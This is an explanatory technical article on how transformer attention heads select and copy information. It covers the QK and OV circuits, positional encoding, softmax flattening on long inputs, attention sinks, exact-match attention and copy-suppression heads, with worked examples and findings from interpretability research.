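# Attention heads as select-and-copy mechanisms

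## What an attention head computes

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. At each position in a text, the head takes a weighted sum of vectors from that position and the ones before it, and adds the result to the network's running record of the current position. A transformer contains many heads, and only they carry information from one position to another. When a head puts nearly all its weight on a single earlier position, the sum is nearly a copy of the vector from that position, and the head works as a select-and-copy mechanism. The main question about such heads is whether the choice of position depends on the content of the tokens, their place in the text, or both.

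*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was built for machine translation. One stack of layers processed the source sentence, and a second generated the translation. Many later language models, including GPT-3, keep only the second stack, which generates text one token at a time.

### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Token boundaries are not always where a reader would expect. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the example of the name "Ralph", which is a single token when it follows a space. At the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, the tokeniser splits it into "R" and "alph". Their vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. At every position in the text, the model outputs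 the probability that each entry is the next token.

The model first replaces each token with a learned vector from an embedding matrix, which has one vector for each vocabulary entry. This vector is the initial state of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every later component reads from and adds to. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The stream then passes through a series of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The stream's state at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus the sum of all head and MLP outputs so far.

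After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one number per vocabulary entry, with higher numbers for more likely continuations. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their total. Because the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum of one term for each head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in full.

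Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. This model can use only the current token to predict the next one, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Feed-forward networks also process one position at a time, so a transformer can use earlier text only through its attention heads.

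A causal mask restricts the head at each position to information from that position and earlier ones. Without the mask, a model in training could read the token it has to predict.

### One head, step by step

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, and let $i$ be the current position. Three learned matrices produce a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to it:

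$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query can be read as the information sought at the current position, the key as the information at position $j$ available for matching, and the value as the information copied from position $j$ if the head attends to it. These descriptions summarize each vector's role in the arithmetic, but training alone determines what the vectors contain. All three vectors are short compared with the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues used 64 entries per head and 512 in the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues put the typical ratio between a tenth and a hundredth.

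The head compares the query with each key by a dot product and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a key. This gives the score:

$$s_j = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of the query and key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, so dot products of 64-entry vectors would have a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products make the softmax's gradients extremely small, which would hamper training.

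A softmax over the scores then gives the attention weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_l}}$$

The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. To apply the causal mask, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get zero weight.

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and a fourth matrix maps the result back to the size of the residual stream:

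$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_j v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O\, o_i$$

Suppose the text has three tokens and the third is the current one. Queries and keys have four entries, and the dot products of the third token's query with the three keys come to 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now let the three values be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The result is

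$$0.67\,(1, 0) + 0.24\,(0, 1) + 0.09\,(1, 1) = (0.76,\ 0.33)$$

The result, (0.76, 0.33), is a blend in which the first token has the most weight and the other tokens share a third. We can't tell from the result alone which values went into it. If the first score were much higher than the others, the result would be close to (1, 0), the first token's value.

The original description of the transformer stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, $W_O$, and adding the outputs. Because heads in the same layer also run independently, it makes sense to describe what a single head does.

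### Where the head attends and what it moves

The four matrices of a head act in pairs, which becomes visible after substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the later steps:

$$s_j = \frac{x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_j\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines the attention scores and, through them, the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the QK circuit. The product $W_O W_V$ belongs to the OV circuit, which separately determines what the head writes once it attends to a given source.

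One argument for studying a head's attention weights separately from what it copies is a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model on a text and record the attention weights $a_j$ of every head, then run it again with those weights held fixed, regardless of the new queries and keys. Each head's output is now a sum of fixed matrices applied to the vectors $x_j$, so it is linear in the head's input. The head is normally nonlinear only because its weights depend on the text.

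The three-token example shows the difference. Suppose the second token's residual vector is doubled, so that its value becomes (0, 2). With frozen attention weights, the result moves from (0.76, 0.33) to about (0.76, 0.58), because the second token's contribution doubles and nothing else changes. Without freezing, the second token's key doubles too, which raises its score from 1 to 2. The weights shift to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the result is (0.53, 1.00).

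Most real models normalise the residual vector before a head reads it, which would cancel a plain doubling. Elhage and colleagues observe that layer normalisation is a fixed linear map plus a constant, except that it also divides by the spread of the vector's entries. The frozen head is therefore linear (up to that constant) only if the divisor is also fixed. They also claim that freezing the heads makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, but this applies to the attention-only models they studied. In a model with feed-forward networks, the path from tokens to logits stays nonlinear even when every head is frozen.

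The split also limits what one head can compute. In the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, a head may attend from "in" to an earlier "keep" and raise the logit of "mind", or attend from "at" to "keep" and raise the logit of "bay". The attention weight depends on both the current token and the source token, but apart from scaling by that weight, what the head writes depends only on the source token. A single head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The trained heads often made errors of this kind.

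Researchers still freeze attention weights, but the drawback has become clearer. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how one internal feature of a model influences another, relied on frozen weights to keep those influences linear. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph showed a strong direct link from the first "Sally" to that prediction. They say this is not a useful explanation, because it leaves out why the model attended to that token rather than any other. For many prompts, they say, this missing part is the crux of the computation.

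Kamath and colleagues use the attention scores to explain why a head attends to a token. A score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the vector at the query position when the vector at the key position is fixed, and vice versa. If each vector is a sum of interpretable parts, the score is therefore a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a query part with a key part. The attention weights are harder to explain than the scores because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all positions. A full explanation of why a head attends to one token must also cover why the others scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find that out.

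### How position enters

Only the mask in these equations depends on the order of the tokens. If the first two tokens in the example are swapped, the weights 0.67 and 0.24 move with their values, and the sum stays the same. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) states more generally that, in attention without a causal mask, the output at one position does not depend on the order of the other inputs. Most designs therefore supply position explicitly, but they differ in where in the computation they do so.

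The first transformer added a position vector to each token's embedding. Vaswani and colleagues built these vectors from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, but learned vectors gave nearly identical results. Either way, the residual stream carries position information that can affect queries, keys and values. Elhage and colleagues used a variant that adds the sinusoidal vectors just before the model computes queries and keys, which keeps position out of the values.

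Rotary positional encoding, or RoPE, also leaves the values alone. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed rotating each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The rotation acts on the entries in pairs, each pair turning at its own speed. With $R$ as the rotation for one step along the text, the dot product becomes

$$(R^i q_i)^\top (R^j k_j) = q_i^\top R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

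so the two absolute positions cancel and only the distance between them remains. In terms of circuits, the QK side now has a different matrix for each distance, $W_Q^\top R^{\,j-i} W_K$, while the OV side is unchanged. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, list Llama 3 and Gemma among the models that use RoPE, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it the most common strategy both for standard multi-head attention and for grouped-query attention, a variant in which several heads share keys and values. A simpler scheme, ALiBi, subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance.

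A model can also work without any positional encoding. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv et al., 2022) compares 1.3-billion-parameter models that differ only in their positional encoding. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, was 13.10 with no encoding, 13.05 with learned position vectors, 12.93 with sinusoidal ones and 12.51 with ALiBi. By the middle layers, a small classifier could predict a token's position from the internal vectors of the model without encodings about as well as from those of the model with learned ones. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask provides this information. The first token can attend only to itself and the tenth can attend to ten positions, so estimating how many positions a token can attend to gives its approximate position. A control experiment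 supports this explanation. When a model was trained to fill in blanks, with attention in both directions and no causal mask, leaving out the encoding raised perplexity to 147, against about 4 with any of the encodings. The comparison doesn't show how the network might count positions.

### Intervening on a head

The equations define what a head can compute, but finding what a particular trained head contributes requires intervening on the running model. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average to see what changes. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, patching a single vector flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Because the QK and OV circuits are separable, an experimenter can also patch either a head's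 attention weights or its values while leaving the other unchanged.

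## When a weighted sum amounts to a copy

A head never copies a value exactly, because softmax gives every visible position some weight. The error depends on how much weight the other positions get and how far their values are from the copied one. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov et al., 2024) compares each position to a memory cell that stores a value, and the attention weights to a choice of which cell to copy. The comparison works when attention is near-one-hot, with one weight close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

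### The copying error

Let $j$ be the position with the largest weight, and drop the index of the current position, so that $o$ is the weighted sum. Because the weights sum to 1, subtracting $v_j$ from $o$ leaves

$$o - v_j = \sum_{l \ne j} a_l\,(v_l - v_j)$$

Each of the other positions pulls the result towards its own value in proportion to its weight. If $D$ is the largest distance between $v_j$ and any other value, then

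$$\lVert o - v_j \rVert \le (1 - a_j)\, D$$

In the earlier three-token example, the copying error is the distance between the result, (0.76, 0.33), and the first token's value, (1, 0), which is about 0.41. The farthest value, (0, 1), is 1.41 away from the first token's value, and the other tokens share a weight of 0.33, so the bound on this error is 0.33 × 1.41, or about 0.47. With a weight of 99% on the first token, the bound would drop to 0.014. The bound applies only to the head's calculation, not to what later layers do with the copied vector.

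### The lead a winner needs

Only the differences between scores affect the weights. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_j}$ makes this explicit:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne j} e^{-(s_j - s_l)}}$$

Suppose there are $N$ positions and the winning score leads every other by at least $\Delta$. Each term in the sum is then at most $e^{-\Delta}$, so

$$a_j \ge \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

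The two sides are equal when all the rivals trail by exactly $\Delta$. In that case, a weight of $w$ requires a lead of $\ln(N-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$.

| Positions | Lead for 50% weight | Lead for 90% weight | Lead for 99% weight | Weight from a lead of 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 0.9% |

A score lead of 6.8 gives the top position about 900 times the weight of any other single position. That is enough for a near copy among 10 positions. Among 1,000 positions, the other 999 weights add up to more than half of the total, so the head returns a blend. Each tenfold increase in length raises the lead needed for a near copy by about 2.3.

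These are differences between scores after the division by $\sqrt{d}$. For a head with 64-entry keys, a lead of 11.5 requires the query's dot product with the right key to exceed its dot product with every other key by 92. That is 11.5 times the standard deviation of the dot product when the entries are random, so training has to align the query with the right key far more closely than chance would.

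The formula describes the worst case, in which every rival is equally close behind. Suppose instead that 9 of the 999 rivals trail by 6.8 and the other 990 trail by 20. The winner's weight is still 99%, because the distant rivals contribute almost nothing. In a long text, how close the output is to a copy therefore depends on how many positions score close to the right one, as well as on the total number of positions.

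### Why attention flattens on long inputs

To keep its weight near 99% on ever longer texts, a winner surrounded by equal rivals would need a lead that grows without limit. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that standard transformers cannot provide one. Let $\delta$ be the spread, the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. No lead can exceed $\delta$, which means that every weight satisfies

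$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{N} \le a_l \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{N}$$

If the spread stays fixed while $N$ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero, including the winner's.

The spread has a fixed limit. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter its first layer come from a finite set. A head's weighted sum is an average of values, which can't lie outside the region that the values span. Feed-forward networks are continuous functions, so they map one closed, bounded region to another. By repeating this argument for each layer, we can show that queries and keys have a maximum length, however long the text is, so their dot products are bounded too.

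This argument also applies to RoPE, since rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged. It doesn't apply to ALiBi, because ALiBi's penalty grows with distance and the scores have no lower limit. But the penalty keeps attention sharp only by suppressing distant positions, so it doesn't help a head that has to copy from far back.

The proof doesn't give the length at which the flattening starts to matter in practice, which depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with maximums of 14.78 and 32.74. At 4,000 positions, a spread of 5.69 caps the largest weight at about 7%, even if every other position has the lowest possible score. A spread of 14.78 allows more than 99%. So only heads with spreads well above the average can copy from a single position at that length.

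A wide spread of scores requires large query and key matrices, because normalisation limits the length of the vectors they act on. Veličković and colleagues suggest two reasons why training keeps the spread moderate. Noise in the training data discourages extreme parameters, and once a softmax is sharp, the gradient that would reduce the lower scores further may vanish.

They also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. The attention weights flattened over the same range. However, the priorities were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the gap between the two highest also shrinks as the set grows. Some of the drop in accuracy probably comes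 from these smaller gaps, which would make the task harder even if the weights never flattened.

The margin formula suggests multiplying every score by $\ln N$, a remedy that Veličković and colleagues credit to earlier work. A lead of $\Delta$ becomes $\Delta \ln N$, and the rivals' terms add up to at most $(N-1)N^{-\Delta}$. For any lead above 1, this total shrinks as the text gets longer. The drawback is that the correction depends only on length, not on how sharp the attention already was.

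Veličković and colleagues propose adaptive temperature, which measures how spread out the weights are and magnifies the differences between scores when the spread is high. Without any retraining, this raised the small model's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. These gains are small, and they call the method ad hoc and still subject to their theorem. Putting all the weight on the highest-scoring item would avoid the theorem, but on long inputs that may be the wrong item, and large transformers tend to train poorly with this rule.

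Adaptive temperature gave a clearer benefit when Gemma 2B was fine-tuned with it on thirty algorithmic tasks, improving results on nearly all of them. Here the model had to be trained with the correction, because it was designed to concentrate all of a head's attention on one token. That is wrong when the item to copy spans several tokens, as numbers in these tasks often do.

Another option is to drop the requirement that the weights sum to 1, for example by passing each score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. This removes the flattening, but Veličković and colleagues warn that it makes ranking positions against each other harder.

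### Repeated values, small values and attention sinks

The largest weight can be a poor guide to whether a head has made a copy. If two positions have a weight of 0.5 each and hold the same value, the head outputs exactly that value, although neither weight is close to 1. The second position's term in the error formula vanishes because $v_l - v_j$ is zero, so the bound should use the combined weight of all positions that hold the value. The head has copied something in this case, but not from any single position. If all the values in a text were nearly equal, even flat attention would return a near copy, and the selection would make no difference.

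Small values cause the opposite problem. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with the smaller weight contributes most of the output. The error bound still holds, but the error is about five times as long as $v_j$, the vector that the head supposedly copied. It makes more sense to judge the error relative to the length of $v_j$.

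Value-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector that the position would contribute to the residual stream:

$$a_j\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

If $W_O$ leaves lengths unchanged, the shares in this example become 15% and 85% instead of 90% and 10%. The measure ignores direction, so two large contributions that point in opposite directions both get high values even though they cancel.

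A large weight on a small value can also be useful. Since the weights have to sum to 1, a head always has to attend to something. If no position matched the query, all the scores would be similar and the head would add an average of many unrelated values to the residual stream. An attention sink prevents this by providing a position, often the first token, that receives the weight when nothing else matches and whose value changes the output very little.

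Suppose a text has 1,000 positions, the sink has a score of 12 and ordinary positions have a score of 0. With no match, the sink gets 99.4% of the weight and the head writes almost nothing. If one position then matches with a score of 17, that position gets 99.3% of the weight and the head copies its value. The sink makes the copy conditional, because a match has to outscore the sink as well as the ordinary positions.

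Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that about 60% of attention weight in Mistral-7B, an open model, falls on sinks. To test whether this weight does anything, he moved it from the sinks and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent positions. In the two layers he reports, this hurt the model more than zeroing the head's output. This fits the idea that a sink lets a head do nothing, since without it the head adds harmful noise.

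Oskin's definition of a sink is broad, though. It includes the first 64 positions, every newline and any position that receives more than 5% of the weight in a stretch of text. It could therefore include some real copying from the start of a text, or from a name that the model attends to repeatedly.

His figures also suggest that most heads don't simply switch on and off. The median head put at least 90% of its weight on sinks in only 3.8% of cases, and a quarter of the heads did so in 22.6% of cases or more. Much of the time, the weight is divided between sinks and other positions. If a head puts 60% of its weight on a sink whose value is close to zero and the other 40% on one position, it writes that position's value at about 40% of its normal size. The vector's direction stays nearly the same, so the result may still be a usable copy.

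### Exact-match attention

Attention can also perform the lookup exactly. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, built transformers whose heads round every entry of their queries and keys to +1 or −1. Each head then returns the value at the latest earlier position whose key equals the query in every entry:

$$o_i = v_\ell, \qquad \ell = \max\{\, j < i : k_j = q_i \,\}$$

If no key matches, the head returns zeros, which serve the same purpose as an attention sink. If several positions match, the head copies from the latest one. It copies without error at any text length. In practice, the head can keep its keys and values in a dictionary, where each new value overwrites the old one with the same key. Lookup time stays about the same as the text grows, until the dictionary nears its capacity.

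An ordinary softmax head could not easily imitate this rule. If a query has 64 entries of +1 or −1, and one key equals it while another differs in a single entry, the dot products are 64 and 62. Dividing by 8 reduces the difference to 0.25, so even with only two positions, the exact match would get just 56% of the weight. To give it nearly all the weight, the head would have to scale up its scores many times over.

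Training has the reverse difficulty, because a hard lookup gives no useful gradient. Brösamle therefore trains with a soft version called stick-breaking attention and sharpens it gradually. This method works backwards from the current position and gives each position a fraction of the weight that is still left. By the final stage, an exact match takes nearly all of it and a mismatch takes a fraction of at most $e^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the sharpness. Brösamle proves that the soft output then differs from the exact lookup by at most

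$$2N e^{-\alpha} \max_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

As in the margin formula, the number of positions multiplies an exponential, so $\alpha$ must be larger for longer texts. When $\alpha$ reaches its final training value of 10, the bound for a text of 2,048 tokens is about 19% of the length of the longest value vector.

In one experiment on the effect of this leaked weight, a model reads a list of token pairs, then the first token of every pair in a new order, and has to supply each one's partner. A two-layer model with exact lookup, trained on lists of 8 pairs, handled lists of 4,096 pairs almost perfectly. The soft version, also trained on 8 pairs, worked only up to a few hundred. Setting its small attention weights to zero at test time largely restored its accuracy at 4,096 pairs. The learned queries and keys were therefore good enough to find the right position, and the leakage spoiled the copy.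 This evidence is more direct than that from the priority task of Veličković and colleagues, because the intervention removes the leakage without changing the learned matching.

Brösamle also gave the models lists in which the same token appeared several times with different partners. The exact-match model predicted the most recent partner, while a softmax transformer spread its predictions over the alternatives. When several tokens match almost equally well but have different values, softmax attention tends to blend those values, even on a short text.

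Exact matching has done less well in language modelling. Exact-match models with 77 million to 834 million parameters only performed as well as softmax transformers with 55% to 57% as many parameters. In the largest model, around 10% of the heads never produced a match. Ordinary heads may benefit from blending several values, which an exact lookup can't do. But Brösamle thinks the training method is partly responsible, and in one model longer training improved the overall predictions while making recall worse. Stick-breaking attention with ordinary, unrounded queries and keys did slightly better than softmax at 77 million parameters, so the problem comes from the rounding or the sharpening. The comparison doesn't show how much blending helps.

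### How often real heads are sharp

Oskin's figures on sinks come from a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B. He ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and recorded where each head's attention weight went at 102,400 query positions. He then set aside the sinks and sorted the other weight into twelve kinds by how the source token related to the current one. These included the previous token, a token 17 to 64 places back, the start of a sentence, and the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Weight on distant function tokens, such as articles and commas, fitted none of the twelve kinds and was left as a remainder. The table combines the kinds into broader groups.

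| Source of the weight | Share outside sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 8 before it | 33.4% |
| Tokens 9 to 64 places back | 19.1% |
| Content tokens 65 or more places back | 18.4% |
| Function tokens 65 or more places back | 17.3% |
| Tokens at or next to an earlier occurrence of the current token | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

Oskin then asked how far each head specialises in one of the twelve kinds. He classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure. For the median head, the most common kind accounted for 23% of its weight outside the sinks.

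These labels describe a head's average behaviour across the novels, and are a poor guide to how sharp its attention is at any one moment. A head could put 99% of its weight on a single token every time, making a near copy, and still count as diffuse if those tokens were split equally among five kinds. A head that always spread its weight evenly over the tokens 17 to 64 places back would count as nearly pure, even though each token got only about 2%. The labels also depend on the categories. When Oskin merged the twelve kinds into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure in reading from nearby tokens.

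Averages can also hide specialised heads. One head in layer 18 put about half of its non-sink weight on tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, while the share across all heads was 1.7%. A head that copies sharply only in rare situations would barely change the averages. The census used one model and one kind of text, in passages much shorter than the 32,768 tokens the model can handle. Novels contain few multiple-choice questions, so the census could easily have missed a head that specialises in picking the answers.

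A direct measurement would record the largest weight at each query position, or the entropy, which is low when a few positions hold most of the weight. Veličković and colleagues plotted the entropy of the first-layer heads in Gemma 2B on the task of finding the maximum of longer and longer lists, and interpreted the result as the same flattening they had seen in their small model. But the entropy of a head that weights every position equally also rises with length, as $\ln N$ for $N$ positions. So a rising curve alone doesn't show whether a head has lost a sharp selection or never made one.

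## What the head copies

Even when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, it passes on only part of that position's vector. The head adds $W_O W_V x_j$ to the residual stream, so the two matrices determine which parts of the source vector $x_j$ are copied and how they are transformed. A head could select the right token and still write nothing useful, or even make that token less likely to come next.

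### What gets through

$W_V$ shrinks the source vector to the head's size, from 512 entries to 64 in the original transformer. $W_O$ expands the result to full size again but can't restore what $W_V$ dropped. The product $W_O W_V$ therefore has rank at most 64 and sends at least 448 of the 512 independent directions to zero. If two source vectors differ only in those directions, the head writes the same output for both.

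We can see what this means for tokens by multiplying out the whole path from a source token to the logits. With $W_E$ as the embedding matrix and $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix, this gives the expanded OV matrix:

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

Each column of $M$ belongs to one source token and lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends only to that token (leaving out normalisation). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most the size of the head. A head that raised only the attended token's logit would need an $M$ with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which would have rank 50,000. So a head that copies tokens has to change other logits as well. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that copying heads mostly raised the logit of the attended token and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens.

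In later layers, the source vector also contains more than the token's own embedding, because earlier heads have added information from other positions. A head can therefore attend to one word and pass on information that came from another. Two heads chained this way act like a single "virtual" head, although Elhage and colleagues found that such chains mattered little in small two-layer models.

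### Four kinds of output

The simplest kind of copying raises the attended token's own logit. In the one-layer models studied in 2021, most heads used much of their capacity for this kind of copying, and their QK circuits limited it to places where the token could plausibly come next.

A head can also copy an attribute of the token, such as number or gender. After "the nurses", it might make "they" and "are" more likely without making "nurses" more likely. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, but they mention this only in passing and give no measurements.

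Other heads write a transformed version of the token. When the tokeniser split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph", some heads in the one-layer models attended from "R" back to an earlier, unsplit " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph".

A head can also lower the logit of the token it attends to. Its attention weights can look just like those of a head that raises the logit, because the difference is entirely in the OV circuit.

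### Measures of copying

Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that shows whether a head copies, so they used the eigenvalues of $M$. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of the same combination in the logits, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If it is positive, the tokens in the combination raise one another's logits. For example, if an eigenvector has positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular ones, a positive eigenvalue means that plural words raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular ones. The measure can therefore also detect the copying of an attribute.

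A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the 2021 one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which agreed with an inspection of the weights by hand.

They also warned that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. Here is an example with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B:

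$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but this head isn't copying. Attending to A lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 3 (first column), and attending to B lowers A's by 2 and raises B's by 4 (second column), so the head promotes B whichever token it attends to. The measure fails because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), point in nearly the same direction. If they were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would rule out this kind of failure.

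The diagonal of $M$ is easier to interpret, since each entry is a token's effect on its own logit. In the one-layer models, these entries were mostly positive. However, the diagonal leaves out the rest of each column, which holds the token's effects on other logits. A token that raises its own logit by 1 and another token's by 5 has a positive diagonal entry, although the head mainly promotes the other token. Counting how often tokens raise their own logit more than any other avoids this problem. A looser count includes tokens whose own logit is among the few raised most, which allows for variants of the token that differ in capitalization or spacing.

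The eigenvalue and diagonal measures aren't independent evidence, because the diagonal entries and the eigenvalues always add up to the same total. In the example, both add up to 3, and the total doesn't show that A's entry is negative. Elhage and colleagues didn't consider any of these measures fully robust.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a more specific test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They studied unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". They suspected that three late heads moved the right name to the output. To check this, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first feed-forward network, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and applied the final normalisation and the unembedding. The head's copy score is the share of 1,000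 samples in which the name's logit was among the top five. All three heads scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

Requiring a top-five place is less strict than requiring first place, but it is still strict with a vocabulary of about 50,000. The score has bigger limitations. It covers only names, and the normalisation removes the size of the output, so a head with a very small output can score as well as one that dominates the prediction. A head that copies only gender would probably fail, and so would one that turns " Ralph" into "alph". The score also assumes perfect attention to one name, and its input lacks everything that the layers between the first and the head's own would have added. Wang and colleagues therefore checked separately, on real prompts, that the three heads wrote more strongly in the direction of a name when they attended to it more, and found a correlation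 above 0.81.

### Copy suppression

Two other heads in GPT-2 small also attended to names, but lowered the logits of those names. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, these heads had a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for the average head. The heads made the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they would limit the model's loss when it was wrong by making its predictions less confident.

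*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what one of these heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), does on ordinary web text. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely. The head selects its source by content, attending to the token that the model is about to predict.

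The weights support both halves of this explanation. On the output side, when L10H7 attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. For this calculation, McDougall and colleagues replaced the raw embeddings in $M$ with the output of the first feed-forward network, which better describes the input that later layers of GPT-2 small use. Subtracting the raw embedding from the residual stream just after that network slightly reduced the model's average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

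To test what the head selects, the researchers used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the same token's. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that simply matched identical tokens might also have produced this result. But the match was much weaker when they built the query from the current token instead of a predicted one.

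They then tested how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains. They kept the head's output from only the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, but only 45% when they measured the size of the change in loss at each token. Parts of the same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so the baseline for comparison is above zero.

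How the head selects tokens is also less well understood than one might infer from the 95.7% figure. When the researchers recalculated the attention using only the predicted-token part of the query, they recovered 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after also allowing for related words and adjusting the scores for each token. Some other part of the query matters too, and they don't know what it represents.

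Function words such as "of", "the" and "their" are among the tokens L10H7 suppresses least. The head often suppresses a close variant of the attended token more than the token itself, for example "prison" when it attends to "prisons". In 42% of the cases where it attended strongly to a token, that token ranked among the ten most suppressed but not first. In about 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as a plural, a different verb form or a capitalized version. One would expect this kind of spillover from a low-rank matrix.

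The head reduces the model's loss on average, although it increases it at almost as many tokens. Its usefulness depends on earlier heads having copied something, so ablating a copying head can make that head look less important than it is. If an experimenter removes the three heads that move the right name to the output, L10H7 and its partner L11H10 have less to suppress, and the right name's score falls less than expected. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later components in this task to these two heads.

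*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) later found the same two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, suppressing words in another task, where the prompt names a country and the model must give a fact about it. Blocking the two heads weakened the suppression of the country's name in layer 10 but raised the probability of the correct answer only slightly. This fits copy suppression, since the country's name already appears in the prompt. But strong suppression remained in layer 11, so something else must suppress the name there.

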